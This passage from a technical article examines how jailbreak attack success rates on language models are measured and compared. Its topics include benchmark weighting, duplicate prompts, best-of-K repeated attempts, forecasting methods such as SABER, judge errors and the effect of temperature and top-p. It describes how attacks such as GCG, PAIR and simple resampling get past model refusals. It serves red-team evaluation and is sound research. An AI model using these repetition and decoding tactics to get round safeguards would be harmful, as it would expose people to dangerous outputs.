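One system is five times as vulnerable as the other, but its measured rate is less than a fifth higher. A judge that applied the policy itself would not count the harmless answers as successful attacks, so the error comes from a poor prompt combined with a judge that checks only for compliance.

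### A fixed list and a wider population

Removing the harmless prompts still leaves open how far the result applies beyond the prompts tested. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes a fixed benchmark from a wider population, as Milletarì and Kundu do. It defines benchmark accuracy as a model's accuracy on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as its accuracy on all potential questions similar to those in the benchmark. Binette and Reiter also take generalized accuracy to be the aim of language-model benchmarks.

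The average score can estimate both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but the uncertainty differs. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, shows this with GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for how the score might change with other questions. As a result, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

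The publication is about correct answers, but the distinction also applies to attacks. Suppose two systems each get the same 50 harmful prompts many times. System A always refuses all of them, while system B always answers the same three and refuses the other 47. B's attack success rate on this list is six percentage points higher, and more attempts would not change that. But the whole difference comes from three prompts, so it is weak evidence about requests that are not on the list.

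"Similar to those in the benchmark" is also a narrower population than it may seem. For AdvBench, it means requests like those the uncensored model wrote. The rate for that population could be far from the rate for real attackers, and even a valid interval would not account for the difference.

### What the mixed models assume

Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models for estimating generalized accuracy. Researchers have already used such models in safety work. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) fitted them to yes/no results from benchmarks that include SafetyBench, with a separate offset for each prompt. For attacks on one system, a simple version is

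ln(*pᵢ* / (1 − *pᵢ*)) = μ + *bᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the success probability of prompt *i*. The left side is the log-odds of success, μ is the log-odds for a typical prompt, and *bᵢ* is the amount by which prompt *i* is easier or harder to break. The model treats the offsets *bᵢ* as random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and estimates μ and σ from the results.

The attack success rate for the wider population is the average of *pᵢ* over that distribution. This average can be well above the success probability for a typical prompt. If μ is −3 and σ is 2, an attempt on a typical prompt succeeds about 5% of the time, but the average over all prompts is about 13%, because a minority of prompts are much easier to break.

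The model's narrower intervals depend on several assumptions, including that the prompts are an unselected sample from a single population and that their offsets follow a bell curve. Attack data may not fit a bell curve well, since some prompts almost never succeed and others almost always do. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) avoids the bell curve by drawing each prompt's success probability from an unknown distribution with some mean and spread, but still assumes that all prompts come from the same distribution. Both approaches also treat repeated attempts on a prompt as independent once its success probability is fixed.

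A statistical model that covers several systems often also assumes that a prompt's difficulty for an attacker, relative to other prompts, is the same on every system. This assumption fails if one developer has trained its system to refuse that prompt. The tester can add terms to the model to allow for such differences, but estimating them takes more data.

NIST notes that mixed models offer some ways to check their assumptions. For example, a plot of the estimated offsets may show two clusters instead of a bell curve. But no plot can show whether the prompts are a fair sample of attackers' requests, because the data contain only the prompts the researchers chose.

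The models also separate variation between prompts from variation between attempts on the same prompt. An attack success rate of 20% could mean that a fifth of the prompts always succeed, or that every prompt succeeds on a fifth of attempts. A developer could repair the first problem by fixing a few specific weaknesses, while the second suggests a weakness across the whole system.

### How weights can reverse a ranking

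An unweighted average over a list of prompts weights each type of harm by its number of prompts. In HarmBench, 100 of the 400 text requests ask for copyrighted material, so copyright makes up a quarter of the average. In JailbreakBench, advice on government decisions counts as much as malware. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grouped the prompts of five other safety benchmarks into six types of harm and found that the mix varied widely. One benchmark concentrated on privacy, while another emphasized self-harm.

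The mix can decide which system looks safer. In this invented example, a tester tries one attack on two systems with 100 prompts:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud (60 prompts) | 10% | 30% |
| Malware (30 prompts) | 30% | 20% |
| Weapons (10 prompts) | 40% | 10% |
| All 100 prompts | 19% | 25% |
| Each category weighted equally | 26.7% | 20% |

The bottom two rows both use the formula

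Weighted ASR = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + *w*₃*r*₃,

where *r* is the attack success rate in a category and *w* is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. System A looks safer with the list's own weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and system B looks safer with weights of one third each. Neither system has changed, and the tester has made no mistake. If malware's weight stays at 0.3, the two systems tie when fraud has a weight of 0.48, and A has the lower rate whenever fraud has more.

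The JailbreakBench results show a reversal of this kind. Chao and colleagues tested an attack called PAIR and grouped the results by where the prompts came from. On the 55 new prompts, the attack succeeded 58% of the time on Vicuna and 65% on GPT-3.5. On the 27 from HarmBench and the related competition, it succeeded 81% of the time on Vicuna and 70% on GPT-3.5. The gaps are only four prompts in the first group and three in the second, so chance could easily explain the reversal. Even so, a tester who used only one group would have published the opposite ranking from a tester who used only the other.

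### Weighting by severity

To weight successes by severity as well, the tester multiplies each term in the formula by a harm score *v*:

Expected harm = *w*₁*v*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂*r*₂ + *w*₃*v*₃*r*₃.

The result is no longer a percentage of requests, so "attack success rate" would be the wrong name for it. In the example, suppose the list's own weights are correct and a fraud success has a harm score of 1. If malware and weapons successes each score 2, the two systems tie at 0.32. If malware and weapons successes each score more than 2, A is the more dangerous system, even though its attack success rate is lower.

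Few people would deny that a success on a weapons prompt is at least twice as bad as one on a fraud prompt, but they could disagree about whether it is 50 or 5,000 times as bad. If weapons prompts get a very high severity score, the ten of them determine almost the entire result. The attack succeeded on four of them with A and on one with B, so a comparison that appears to rest on 100 prompts depends almost entirely on a difference of three successes. A tester who plans to weight by severity should therefore include many more prompts from the most severe category than its frequency would justify. The weights can then correct for the surplus.

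### Near-duplicates as accidental weights

Repeating a request in the test prompts gives it more weight in the attack success rate, even if nobody intended that. Suppose a list of ten prompts has six versions of one request, all refused, and four other distinct requests, two of which succeed. The success rate is 20% if each prompt counts equally, but 40% if each distinct request does.

Golchin and Wetter measured how similar the prompts in each set are to one another. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of the AdvBench prompts were nearly identical to at least one other prompt in the set. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, with 16% at 0.85. These figures depend on the threshold, and prompts with similar wording can have different goals, but the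 threshold alone can't explain such a large difference between AdvBench and GSM8K.

Duplicates also make results look more certain than they are. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, found that its 200 questions about harmful topics contained only 162 distinct ones, and that an interval based on 200 independent questions would be too narrow by a factor of 1.11. That factor applies if the tester keeps one question from each group of near-duplicates. If the tester averages all 200 and the questions in a group always succeed or fail together, the factor is about 1.56, because the largest groups, of 12, nine and seven questions, have so much influence on the average.

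Removing duplicates is usually right if the claim is about distinct goals. If the claim is about traffic, keeping them can be right, because a request that attackers make often should count for more. This doesn't justify the repetition in AdvBench, which reflects how a model generated the prompts rather than how often attackers make each request.

### Prompts that developers have trained against

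A public list also becomes less informative as developers use it. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026), for example, used 250 AdvBench requests to train models to refuse. A low attack success rate on those requests afterwards could mean a model has learned to recognize them, or that it has become better at refusing harmful requests in general. The researchers used HarmBench for testing and checked it for overlap with the training requests. They found no duplicated prompts but some related goals, and they do not claim the two sets are fully independent.

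Overlap with safety training data varies greatly between test sets. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found 2 of the 520 AdvBench prompts in its safety training data, but 196 of 1,000 BeaverTails prompts. It left the overlapping BeaverTails prompts out of its results. If a model refused all 196 and an attack succeeded on 10% of the others, the attack success rate over all 1,000 would be 8.0%.

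HarmBench forbids developers to tune attacks or defenses on its test prompts or on others with the same meaning, but outsiders usually can't check whether a company has followed this rule. One solution is to keep the test set secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a program, announced in July 2026, that tests models on data their developers cannot see. But secrecy also stops outsiders from finding flawed prompts, such as the harmless dating-app question that Chouldechova and colleagues discovered by reading the prompts. A tester could publish a random part of a secret set for inspection and keep the rest hidden.

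### If nobody can define the population

Harmful requests can be worded in endless ways, attackers change their goals, and people disagree about what is harmful. Some readers will object that such requests therefore have no true population. Much of this objection is correct, so a claim such as "this system stops 95% of attacks" isn't justified unless the tester says which attacks and requests the figure covers.

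A claim about a fixed list of requests, such as "this attack succeeded on 30 of these 50 requests, and that one on 12", is descriptive and doesn't require the list to represent a wider population. Such a claim can show that a safeguard fails on particular requests, or that an update has made a system worse at refusing them. A reader who wants to extend it to other requests needs a separate reason to think the results would be similar.

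A tester can make a somewhat broader claim by declaring how much each category counts and why. The weighted rate then has a definite meaning even if no group of attackers matches the weights exactly, just as a consumer price index does even though few households buy exactly its published basket of goods. The tester should choose the weights before seeing the results, since someone who chose them afterwards could make either system in the example look better than the other.

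Weights only correct the mix of categories. If the fraud prompts are all clumsy requests for phishing emails, giving fraud the right weight does not make them representative of fraud. To make them more representative, the tester has to collect fraud prompts from more sources, such as fraud investigators and records of past misuse.

Readers who disagree with the declared weights can apply their own if the tester publishes the rate and number of prompts for each category. If one system has the lower rate in every category, it has the lower average under any weighting. In other cases, readers still don't need exact weights. For example, if malware makes up 30% of the requests they are worried about, they can choose between A and B by deciding whether fraud makes up more or less than 48%.

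## What happens to the rate when an attacker may try again?

An attacker who gets a refusal can send the same request again, or use software to send it a thousand times. More tries could raise all the category rates in the last example, but not necessarily by the same amount, so the ranking of the two systems could change even if the weights stayed the same.

If every attempt on a prompt succeeds with the same probability *p*, whatever happened on earlier attempts, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 minus the chance that all of them fail, or

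1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p* = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 98% after 392. When *p* is small, this chance depends almost entirely on the product of *p* and the number of attempts, *K*, so a prompt with *p* = 0.001 takes about ten times as many attempts to reach 63%.

### 392 responses against one

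Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their attack, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Chouldechova and colleagues worked out what each figure counted.

Generation Exploitation keeps the prompt fixed and varies the decoding settings. For each prompt, it drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 in total. A scoring model picked one of them, and the judge assessed only that one. GCG refined the text it adds to a prompt over 500 steps, then drew a single response to the final version.

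The scoring step matters little, since the rate was only modestly higher when Chouldechova and colleagues let the judge look at every response instead. The 89% is therefore close to an at-least-once rate with *K* = 392, while the 31% is a one-shot rate. Even a weak attack, with a success probability of 0.0056 per attempt on every prompt, would reach 89% in 392 attempts. In a replication with 100 harmful prompts, a single response succeeded about 20% of the time under most settings, so repetition probably explains much of the published gap.

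They suggest that a fairer test would take 392 of the 500 versions GCG produced along the way and count a prompt as a success if any of those 392 worked.

The original comparison could be defended on the grounds of computing power. GCG's search uses a lot of it, and generating 392 plain responses may take less than producing one finished GCG prompt. An attacker with a fixed amount of computing power might then do better with Generation Exploitation. To support that claim, a tester would have to report both attacks' rates for the same amount of computing.

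### One-shot rates that grow at different speeds

The formula applies to one prompt at a time. A test set contains many prompts, and the growth of its average rate depends on how the successes are spread among them. These three invented systems all have a one-shot rate of 1%:

| | *K* = 1 | *K* = 10 | *K* = 100 | *K* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has *p* = 0.01 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
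| Ten prompts in 100 have *p* = 0.1, the rest 0 | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| One prompt in 100 always succeeds, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

To distinguish these systems, a test must collect more than one response per prompt. Ten attempts on each of 100 prompts would produce about ten successes on each of the three systems, but on the last one all ten would come from the same prompt.

The top and bottom rows are the extremes. For a given one-shot rate *q*, the at-least-once rate is highest when all prompts are equally hard, which gives 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴷ, and lowest when each prompt either always or never succeeds, which gives *q*. This is because an increase in a prompt's success probability *p* matters most when *p* is near zero. Raising *p* from 0 to 0.01 adds 63 percentage points to the prompt's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.11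 adds almost nothing.

GCG's published rate is 31%. Under these limits, the rate could have been anywhere from 31% to nearly 100% if the attacker had drawn 392 responses to each finished GCG prompt, so the published comparison can settle little.

### Why the hardest prompts control the growth

After *K* attempts, the prompts that have not yet succeeded are mostly those with a per-attempt success probability below about 1/*K*. How far the rate rises between 100 and 1,000 attempts therefore depends on how many prompts have probabilities between roughly 0.001 and 0.01.

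A test with 100 attempts per prompt provides little information about prompts that rarely succeed. A prompt with *p* = 0.002 fails 100 times in a row about 82% of the time, yet it has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who uses each prompt's observed success rate as *p* in the formula will usually enter zero for this prompt and forecast that it never succeeds. The forecast for the whole test set therefore tends to be too low.

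Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied the shape of the growth curve with data from repeated attacks on 159 HarmBench prompts. On any single prompt, the chance that all attempts fail shrinks exponentially. Averaged over prompts, the curve for most of the models was much slower and followed a power law:

−ln(at-least-once rate) ≈ *aK*⁻ᵇ,

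where *a* and *b* are constants for a given model and attack. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, for large *K*, this pattern appears when the number of prompts near *p* = 0 itself follows a power law, and (under mild conditions) only then. Each hard prompt gives way exponentially, but there are always some harder ones left. Llama 3 8B was an exception that fits the explanation. Every prompt broke within the attempts allowed, so there was no long tail of very hard prompts to slow the average down, and its rate rose faster than a power law.

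*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) had already fitted power laws to forecast rates for larger numbers of attempts, but the forecasts were consistently too low for some models.

### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, start from the distribution of success probabilities instead of the curve. Their method, SABER, assumes that success probabilities across prompts follow a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has a shape set by two positive numbers, α and β. SABER also assumes that attempts on the same prompt are independent. Each attempt repeats the whole process, including the attacker's wording, the target's response and the judge's label.

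The share of prompts that remain unbroken after *K* attempts is the average of (1 − *p*)ᴷ over the Beta distribution. It has an exact formula,

Unbroken share = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + *K*) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + *K*)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. For large *K* this simplifies to

Unbroken share ≈ *cK*⁻ᵅ, with *c* = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β).

Making ten times as many attempts therefore multiplies the unbroken share by 10⁻ᵅ. With α = 0.37 the share falls to 43% of its earlier value, and with α = 0.16 only to 69%. A small α means that many prompts have a per-attempt success probability close to zero, so the attack success rate grows slowly at large budgets. One passage in the paper reverses this relationship, which clearly contradicts the formula.

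To make a forecast, the tester runs *n* attempts on each prompt, finds the α and β that best explain the numbers of successes, and extends the observed rate:

Forecast for *K* = 1 − (1 − observed rate after *n*) × (*n*/*K*)ᵅ.

If an attack with α = 0.37 has broken 75% of the prompts after 100 attempts, the forecast for 1,000 is 1 − 0.25 × 0.43, or about 89%.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench prompts with every combination of three attacks, two target models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts per prompt to establish the rates for up to 1,000 attempts, then forecast the rate at 1,000 from 100 of those attempts. The average error across the twelve combinations was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 when they put each prompt's observed share of successes straight into the formula. The paper's abstract also gives 1.66, but its introduction gives 1.25.

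The error varied between forecasts. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, SABER predicted 82.5% when the measured rate was 88.6%. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was exact. A forecast that is too low is the more dangerous mistake for a developer deciding whether a system is safe enough.

The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to break 95% of the prompts. Using 200 attempts per prompt, Feng and colleagues predicted that three combinations would need 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223. The third prediction required little extrapolation, since 200 attempts had already brought the rate close to 95%.

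The same experiments show why the number of attempts can determine which attack ranks higher. On GPT-4.1-mini, with the HarmBench classifier as judge, the ADV-LLM attack had a higher one-shot rate than an attack that randomly alters the spelling of the request. By 15 attempts, the random-spelling attack had the higher rate, and at 1,000 attempts its rate was 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

The fitted Beta distributions suggest why repetition helps the random alterations more. ADV-LLM's distribution has peaks at both ends, so it breaks some prompts almost every time and others hardly ever, and more tries add little. The random alterations have a modest chance on many more prompts. The average of a Beta distribution is α / (α + β), which gives one-shot rates of about 27% for ADV-LLM and 15% for the random alterations. A paper that reported only these rates would have called ADV-LLM the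 stronger attack, even though the random alterations are stronger when the attacker has 15 tries.

### Prompts that never break

A Beta distribution gives no weight to a probability of exactly zero. SABER therefore treats every prompt as breakable, and its forecast approaches 100% for any system if *K* is large enough. That forecast must be wrong for a product whose filter blocks a particular request every time.

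Feng and colleagues acknowledge the problem in an appendix and describe an extension. If a share π of the prompts can never be broken, the forecast becomes

(1 − π)(1 − *cK*⁻ᵅ),

which levels off at 1 − π. Their main forecasts don't use it.

The forecast can depend heavily on whether some prompts can never be broken. Suppose an attack has broken 70% of the prompts after 100 attempts and α is 0.5. The standard forecast is 91% after 1,000 attempts and 97% after 10,000. If 20% of all prompts can never be broken, and the other unbroken 10% shrink at the same speed as before, the rate is only 77% after 1,000 attempts and 79% after 10,000. These cases are hard to distinguish with 100 attempts per prompt, because a prompt with *p* = 0.0001 also remains unbroken after 100 attempts 99% of the time.

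As with the breakable share, one could reply that every prompt can be broken if there is no filter. The forecast would then be correct in the limit, but an attacker might need billions of attempts to reach the forecast rate.

The Beta distribution also fits some data poorly. In Feng and colleagues' own checks, nine of the twelve combinations passed, one was borderline and two failed. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that a single Beta distribution could not describe its results, because some prompts broke on nearly every attempt and many others never broke in 100 attempts. It therefore added a separate group of prompts with zero probability of breaking.

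*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) raises the opposite objection, that a power law fitted to a small budget forecasts too low a success rate for a large one. In experiments with five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, the growth did not follow a clean power law, because the exponent changed with the number of attempts. Biroli replaces the Beta distribution with a roughly log-normal one, in which very hard prompts become rare much faster as *p* approaches zero. The share of unbroken prompts then falls faster and faster. A prompt that never broke in the test counts as having a low but unknown probability of breaking.

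SABER's forecasts would be too high if some prompts were unbreakable, and too low if the tail were log-normal. The errors at 1,000 attempts are mostly underestimates, but we can infer little from them about a million attempts, where unbreakable prompts would matter more. Feng and colleagues checked forecasts up to 1,000 attempts and Biroli up to 10,000. A forecast far beyond those budgets depends mainly on prompts that no test has broken, and a good fit to the easier prompts is weak evidence about them.

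All of these models assume that the attacker keeps making the same kind of attempt. An attacker who learns from refusals may succeed more often than the curve predicts. One who uses a monitored service may be suspended before reaching 1,000 attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out proprietary models partly because sending them harmful queries often led to account suspensions.

### Asking again without an attack

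If repetition alone raises the rate, an attack that uses 50 attempts should be compared with 50 attempts at the original request. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks on eight models, giving the attacks about 50 attempts at each prompt but the baseline only one. For the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the baseline rate was 31% and the best attack's rate was 88%.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 prompts to that model 50 times each, unchanged, at a high temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. Against this rate, the best attack's apparent advantage shrinks from 57 points to five. Most of the other attacks in the original comparison had rates below 60% on this model, so they look worse than resending the same prompts.

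The five-point gap is only a rough estimate, because the two studies used different judges. Many of the 160 prompts are also barely harmful, like the one about dating apps, and a model that sometimes answers such a prompt will almost certainly answer it within 50 tries. Plain repetition might work much less well on more serious requests. Even so, if an attack doesn't clearly beat repetition under the same judge, settings and budget, we can't conclude that its wording adds anything.

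Nguyen and colleagues used a lower temperature and unchanged requests that the same model normally refuses. None of the requests succeeded with one response each, but between 40% and 50% did with 100, according to their Qwen3 judge and their own informal reading.

These results don't contradict each other. If every request had a success probability of 0.01 per response, a test that sampled one response to each of 50 requests would record no successes about 60% of the time. With 100 responses per request, we would expect at least one success on 63% of requests. A small test with one attempt per request can therefore record no successes even when the model is seriously vulnerable to a user who keeps trying.

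Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers rarer without ruling them out. They treat this as a hypothesis because repeated sampling also produced incoherent text that some judges accepted. Judging errors probably do not explain the whole increase, based on their informal reading of the responses, but nobody has yet checked those responses against a written definition of success.

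### A ranking that reversed with the budget

The two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini switched rank within one set of attempts, counted at different values of *K*. Nguyen and colleagues found another reversal by rerunning two attacks on Vicuna with different budgets, using 50 requests and the Qwen3 judge.

| | Original budget | Rate | Changed budget | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | One response | 32% | Five responses | 66% |
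| Rewriting | Five searches of up to five rounds | 64% | One search of up to five rounds | 16% |

Rewriting led by 32 points when one attack could get at most one response from the target for each request and the other could get up to 25. When both attacks could get at most five, rewriting trailed by 50 points.

DeepInception's increase is about what repeated attempts should produce. Its one-shot rate is 32%. After five independent attempts, the rate must be at least 32%, which it would be if each request always or never succeeded, and at most 85%, which it would be if all requests were equally hard. The observed rate is 66%, within that range.

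The fall in the rewriting attack's rate is harder to explain. Each round builds on the one before, so the attempts within a search are not independent. Cutting five searches to one reduced both the number of responses and the number of different starting points, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. A single search of 25 rounds would have kept the original number of responses while removing the extra starting points. Nguyen and colleagues point out this confound. They did not repeat the runs to see how much the rates vary by chance.

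Attacks compared at the same number of responses can still make different numbers of calls to the target model. The rewriting attack also calls the model to rephrase requests and check for refusals, while DeepInception uses a fixed template. A ranking at five responses per request could therefore look different at an equal number of calls. Plotting the rate against the number of responses, and again against the number of calls, would show where the attacks' curves cross.

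### False positives add up

The judge also gets *K* chances to make a mistake. Suppose a system is perfectly safe and the judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless responses as successes. If these errors are independent, the share of prompts with at least one false success after *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.01)ᴷ,

which is 39% after 50 attempts and 63% after 100. A judge that would add one point to a one-shot rate can therefore make a perfectly safe system look as if it failed on most prompts.

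The judge's errors are probably not independent. A model may refuse a given request in nearly the same words every time, and the judge will then tend to grade all of those refusals correctly or all of them wrongly. If the judge always errs on one prompt in 100 and never on the others, the false rate stays at 1% however often the attacker tries. With a 1% error rate, the false rate will usually lie between 1% and 63%, and the tester can measure it by giving the judge, for each prompt, *K* responses that people have confirmed to be harmless.

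False successes concentrate on the prompts that are hardest to break. If a judge recognizes 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, about 99% of the responses it flags are truly harmful on a prompt with *p* = 0.5, but only about 8% are on a prompt with *p* = 0.001. If every prompt had *p* = 0.001, the true rate after 100 attempts would be 10%, but the measured rate would average 67%.

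Researchers have seen the same pattern outside safety testing. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) looked at models that write many programs until one passes a set of tests. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the hard tasks that remained, a program that passed was more likely to contain a hidden bug. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) asked human experts to recheck mathematical answers that an automatic checker had accepted, and found that the share of wrong ones grew with the number of samples needed to get an accepted answer. By the same logic, a tester with little time for manual checks should start with the prompts that succeeded only after many attempts.

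Judging errors also affect forecasts. Feng and colleagues relied on the judge's labels to count successes, both in the 100 attempts they used for the forecast and in the rate they tried to predict. Low forecast error therefore shows that SABER predicts the judge's future labels well, including the false ones. If a judge has a small chance of recording a false success on every prompt, the recorded rate approaches 100% as attempts increase, even for a perfectly safe system.

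*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each prompt instead of stopping at the first. Suppose 22% of flagged responses are truly harmful, roughly the share that its human labels imply, and the errors are independent. A set of five then contains at least one truly harmful response about 71% of the time. But the 22% is an average over prompts. If a prompt can't be broken, all five flagged responses are false positives, which can only be discovered by reading them. Collecting more flagged responses also takes more attempts, so the tester still has to fix *K* in advance.

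### Stopping at the first success

Many attacks make no further attempts on a prompt once the judge records a success. Stopping early saves money and leaves the at-least-once rate unchanged, because further attempts can't undo a success. But it distorts the success rate per attempt, since easy prompts get few attempts and hard ones get many.

With a cap of *K*, the expected number of attempts on a prompt is

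[1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ] / *p*,

or *K* if *p* is zero. This is why, in the earlier example with the phishing, malware and nerve agent prompts, the pooled rate was only 0.07 while the one-shot rate was 0.183.

Dividing successes by attempts separately for each prompt and then averaging overestimates the one-shot rate instead. A run on the phishing prompt (*p* = 0.5) that succeeds immediately counts as 1 out of 1, one that succeeds on the second attempt counts as 1 out of 2, and so on. These fractions average about 0.69 instead of 0.5. For all three prompts together, the result is about 0.27. The same stopped runs can therefore give an estimate less than half the one-shot rate or about 50% above it, depending on how the tester divides. Using only the first attempt on each prompt avoids both errors but discards most of the data.

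Stopping at the first flagged response causes another problem if the judge is wrong. Suppose the judge flags the first response to a prompt, the run ends, and a person later finds that response harmless. The tester doesn't know whether the second or third attempt would have succeeded. Counting such prompts as failures makes the corrected rate too low, and counting them as successes makes it too high. Nguyen and colleagues note a related difficulty when a second judge assesses the saved responses, because the first judge's decisions determined which responses exist.

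A tester who can afford it can make the same number of attempts, *n*, on every prompt and save all the responses. If *c* of the *n* attempts on a prompt succeeded, the estimated chance of at least one success in a smaller budget of *K* attempts is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *K*) / C(*n*, *K*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. This is the chance that *K* attempts picked at random from the *n* include a success. For a prompt with two successes in 100 attempts, it is 19% for a budget of ten. Averaging over the prompts gives the one-shot rate at *K* = 1 and the at-least-once rate for every budget up to *n*, without a Beta distribution or any other assumption about how the prompts differ.

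## How do decoding settings and attack configurations change the rate?

A success rate for any attempt budget holds only for the settings the tester used to collect the responses. These include the target system's settings, such as its temperature and filters, and the attack's own settings. Changing them can greatly change the at-least-once rate even when the one-shot rate hardly changes.

### Temperature, top-k and top-p

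Two common settings besides temperature, top-k and top-p sampling, remove unlikely tokens before the model picks the next one. Top-k keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than *p* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026, *Stochastic CHAOS*). Either can make a harmful response impossible, which a temperature above zero cannot do by itself.

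The settings also interact. In the earlier example with two possible opening tokens, "Sorry" has a probability of 88% at temperature 1 and "Sure" has 12%. If top-p is 0.8, "Sorry" exceeds the limit alone, so the software drops "Sure" and the response always opens with "Sorry". At temperature 2, "Sorry" falls to 73%, the software has to keep "Sure" as well, and the chance of opening with "Sure" jumps from zero to 27%. (This assumes that the software applies the temperature before top-p, as most does.)

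In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of temperature on the coherence of Llama 3.1 8B's responses depended on the rule for removing unlikely tokens. Under the model's default top-p of 0.9, their detector flagged 70.5% of responses as incoherent at temperature 1.5 and nearly all of them at 2.0. When they switched to another rule, the text stayed coherent at the same temperatures. Readers therefore need to know the other decoding settings to tell whether a reported temperature produced readable text.

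### A flat average and a rising at-least-once rate

Chouldechova and colleagues measured how decoding settings affect individual prompts. They repeated the experiment behind Generation Exploitation, the attack that varies these settings, with the original 100 harmful prompts and 49 decoding configurations. They drew 49 responses per prompt under each configuration, or 240,100 responses per model, and then added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0.

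On the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the at-least-once rate for 49 attempts rose as temperature, *k* or *p* increased. The two rates behaved differently because, at higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed on a given attempt, but fewer had almost no chance of succeeding. These changes roughly canceled out in the one-shot rate, which averages over prompts.

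Two invented sets of ten prompts show how this works:

| | One attempt | Five attempts | 49 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature: two prompts with *p* = 1, eight with *p* = 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| High temperature: two prompts with *p* = 0.6, eight with *p* = 0.1 | 20% | 53% | over 99% |

The higher temperature helps an attacker who needs only one success and can keep trying, but it hurts an attacker who needs the attack to work every time, because the chance of five successes in a row falls from 20% to under 2%.

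Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that more random decoding settings raise the success rate only when combined with many attempts and a rule that counts any success. The evidence for this is weaker on the 7-billion-parameter version, where the one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature. In four newer models, Larsen also found that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 made results more variable without raising the average. The share of prompts whose label changed across five runs rose from 7.8% to 19.4%, while full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0% of responses. Larsen suspects that some high-temperature responses were too incoherent to count as help.

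### Does a report need to give the temperature?

Monteuuis and colleagues changed the target's temperature from 0 to 1 when it responded to finished attack prompts. The success rate moved by at most 18 percentage points, in no steady direction, and the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. They infer that the temperature "need not be reported", which seems to conflict with the rising at-least-once rate. But later in the same paper, they call reporting it good practice.

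The two studies mostly estimate different things. Monteuuis and colleagues let each attack find its prompt, then tested that prompt at each temperature. They seem to have judged a single response repeatedly, since ten verdicts gave the same rate as one when the judge was deterministic. Their result is close to a one-shot rate for the finished prompt, and Chouldechova and colleagues also found the one-shot rate fairly insensitive to temperature. It does not measure the chance that at least one of 49 fresh responses succeeds, which is what temperature affects most.

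The size of the experiment is also unclear, because the paper mentions both 10 and 1,000 prompts. With 10 prompts and five runs of each, two rates near 50% would typically differ by about ten points by chance if the runs were independent, so the experiment could easily miss a real effect of that size. With 1,000 prompts, a swing of 18 points would be far too large to be chance. It would also be more than twice the average effect of the attacks in the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, where the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% to 18.7%. Neither prompt count is a good reason to leave the temperature out of a report. The finding does suggest that ranking these particular attacks by this particular rate would probably give the same order at a different temperature.

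### Tests that use only greedy decoding

Joshi and colleagues argue that safety tests under greedy decoding systematically underestimate risk, because rare but dangerous responses appear only when the tester samples many times. They also point out that repeatable output helps attackers, because a prompt that works once keeps working.

Howard and colleagues gave 2,650 prompts to seven open models, including Qwen3.8 27B and three Gemma 4 models, and selected the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding. They then sampled ten responses to each of these prompts at three temperatures. At temperature 2.0, an average of 91.9% of the individual responses were still refusals, but between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent response that was not a refusal. At temperature 1.0, the range was 3.2% to 17.2%.

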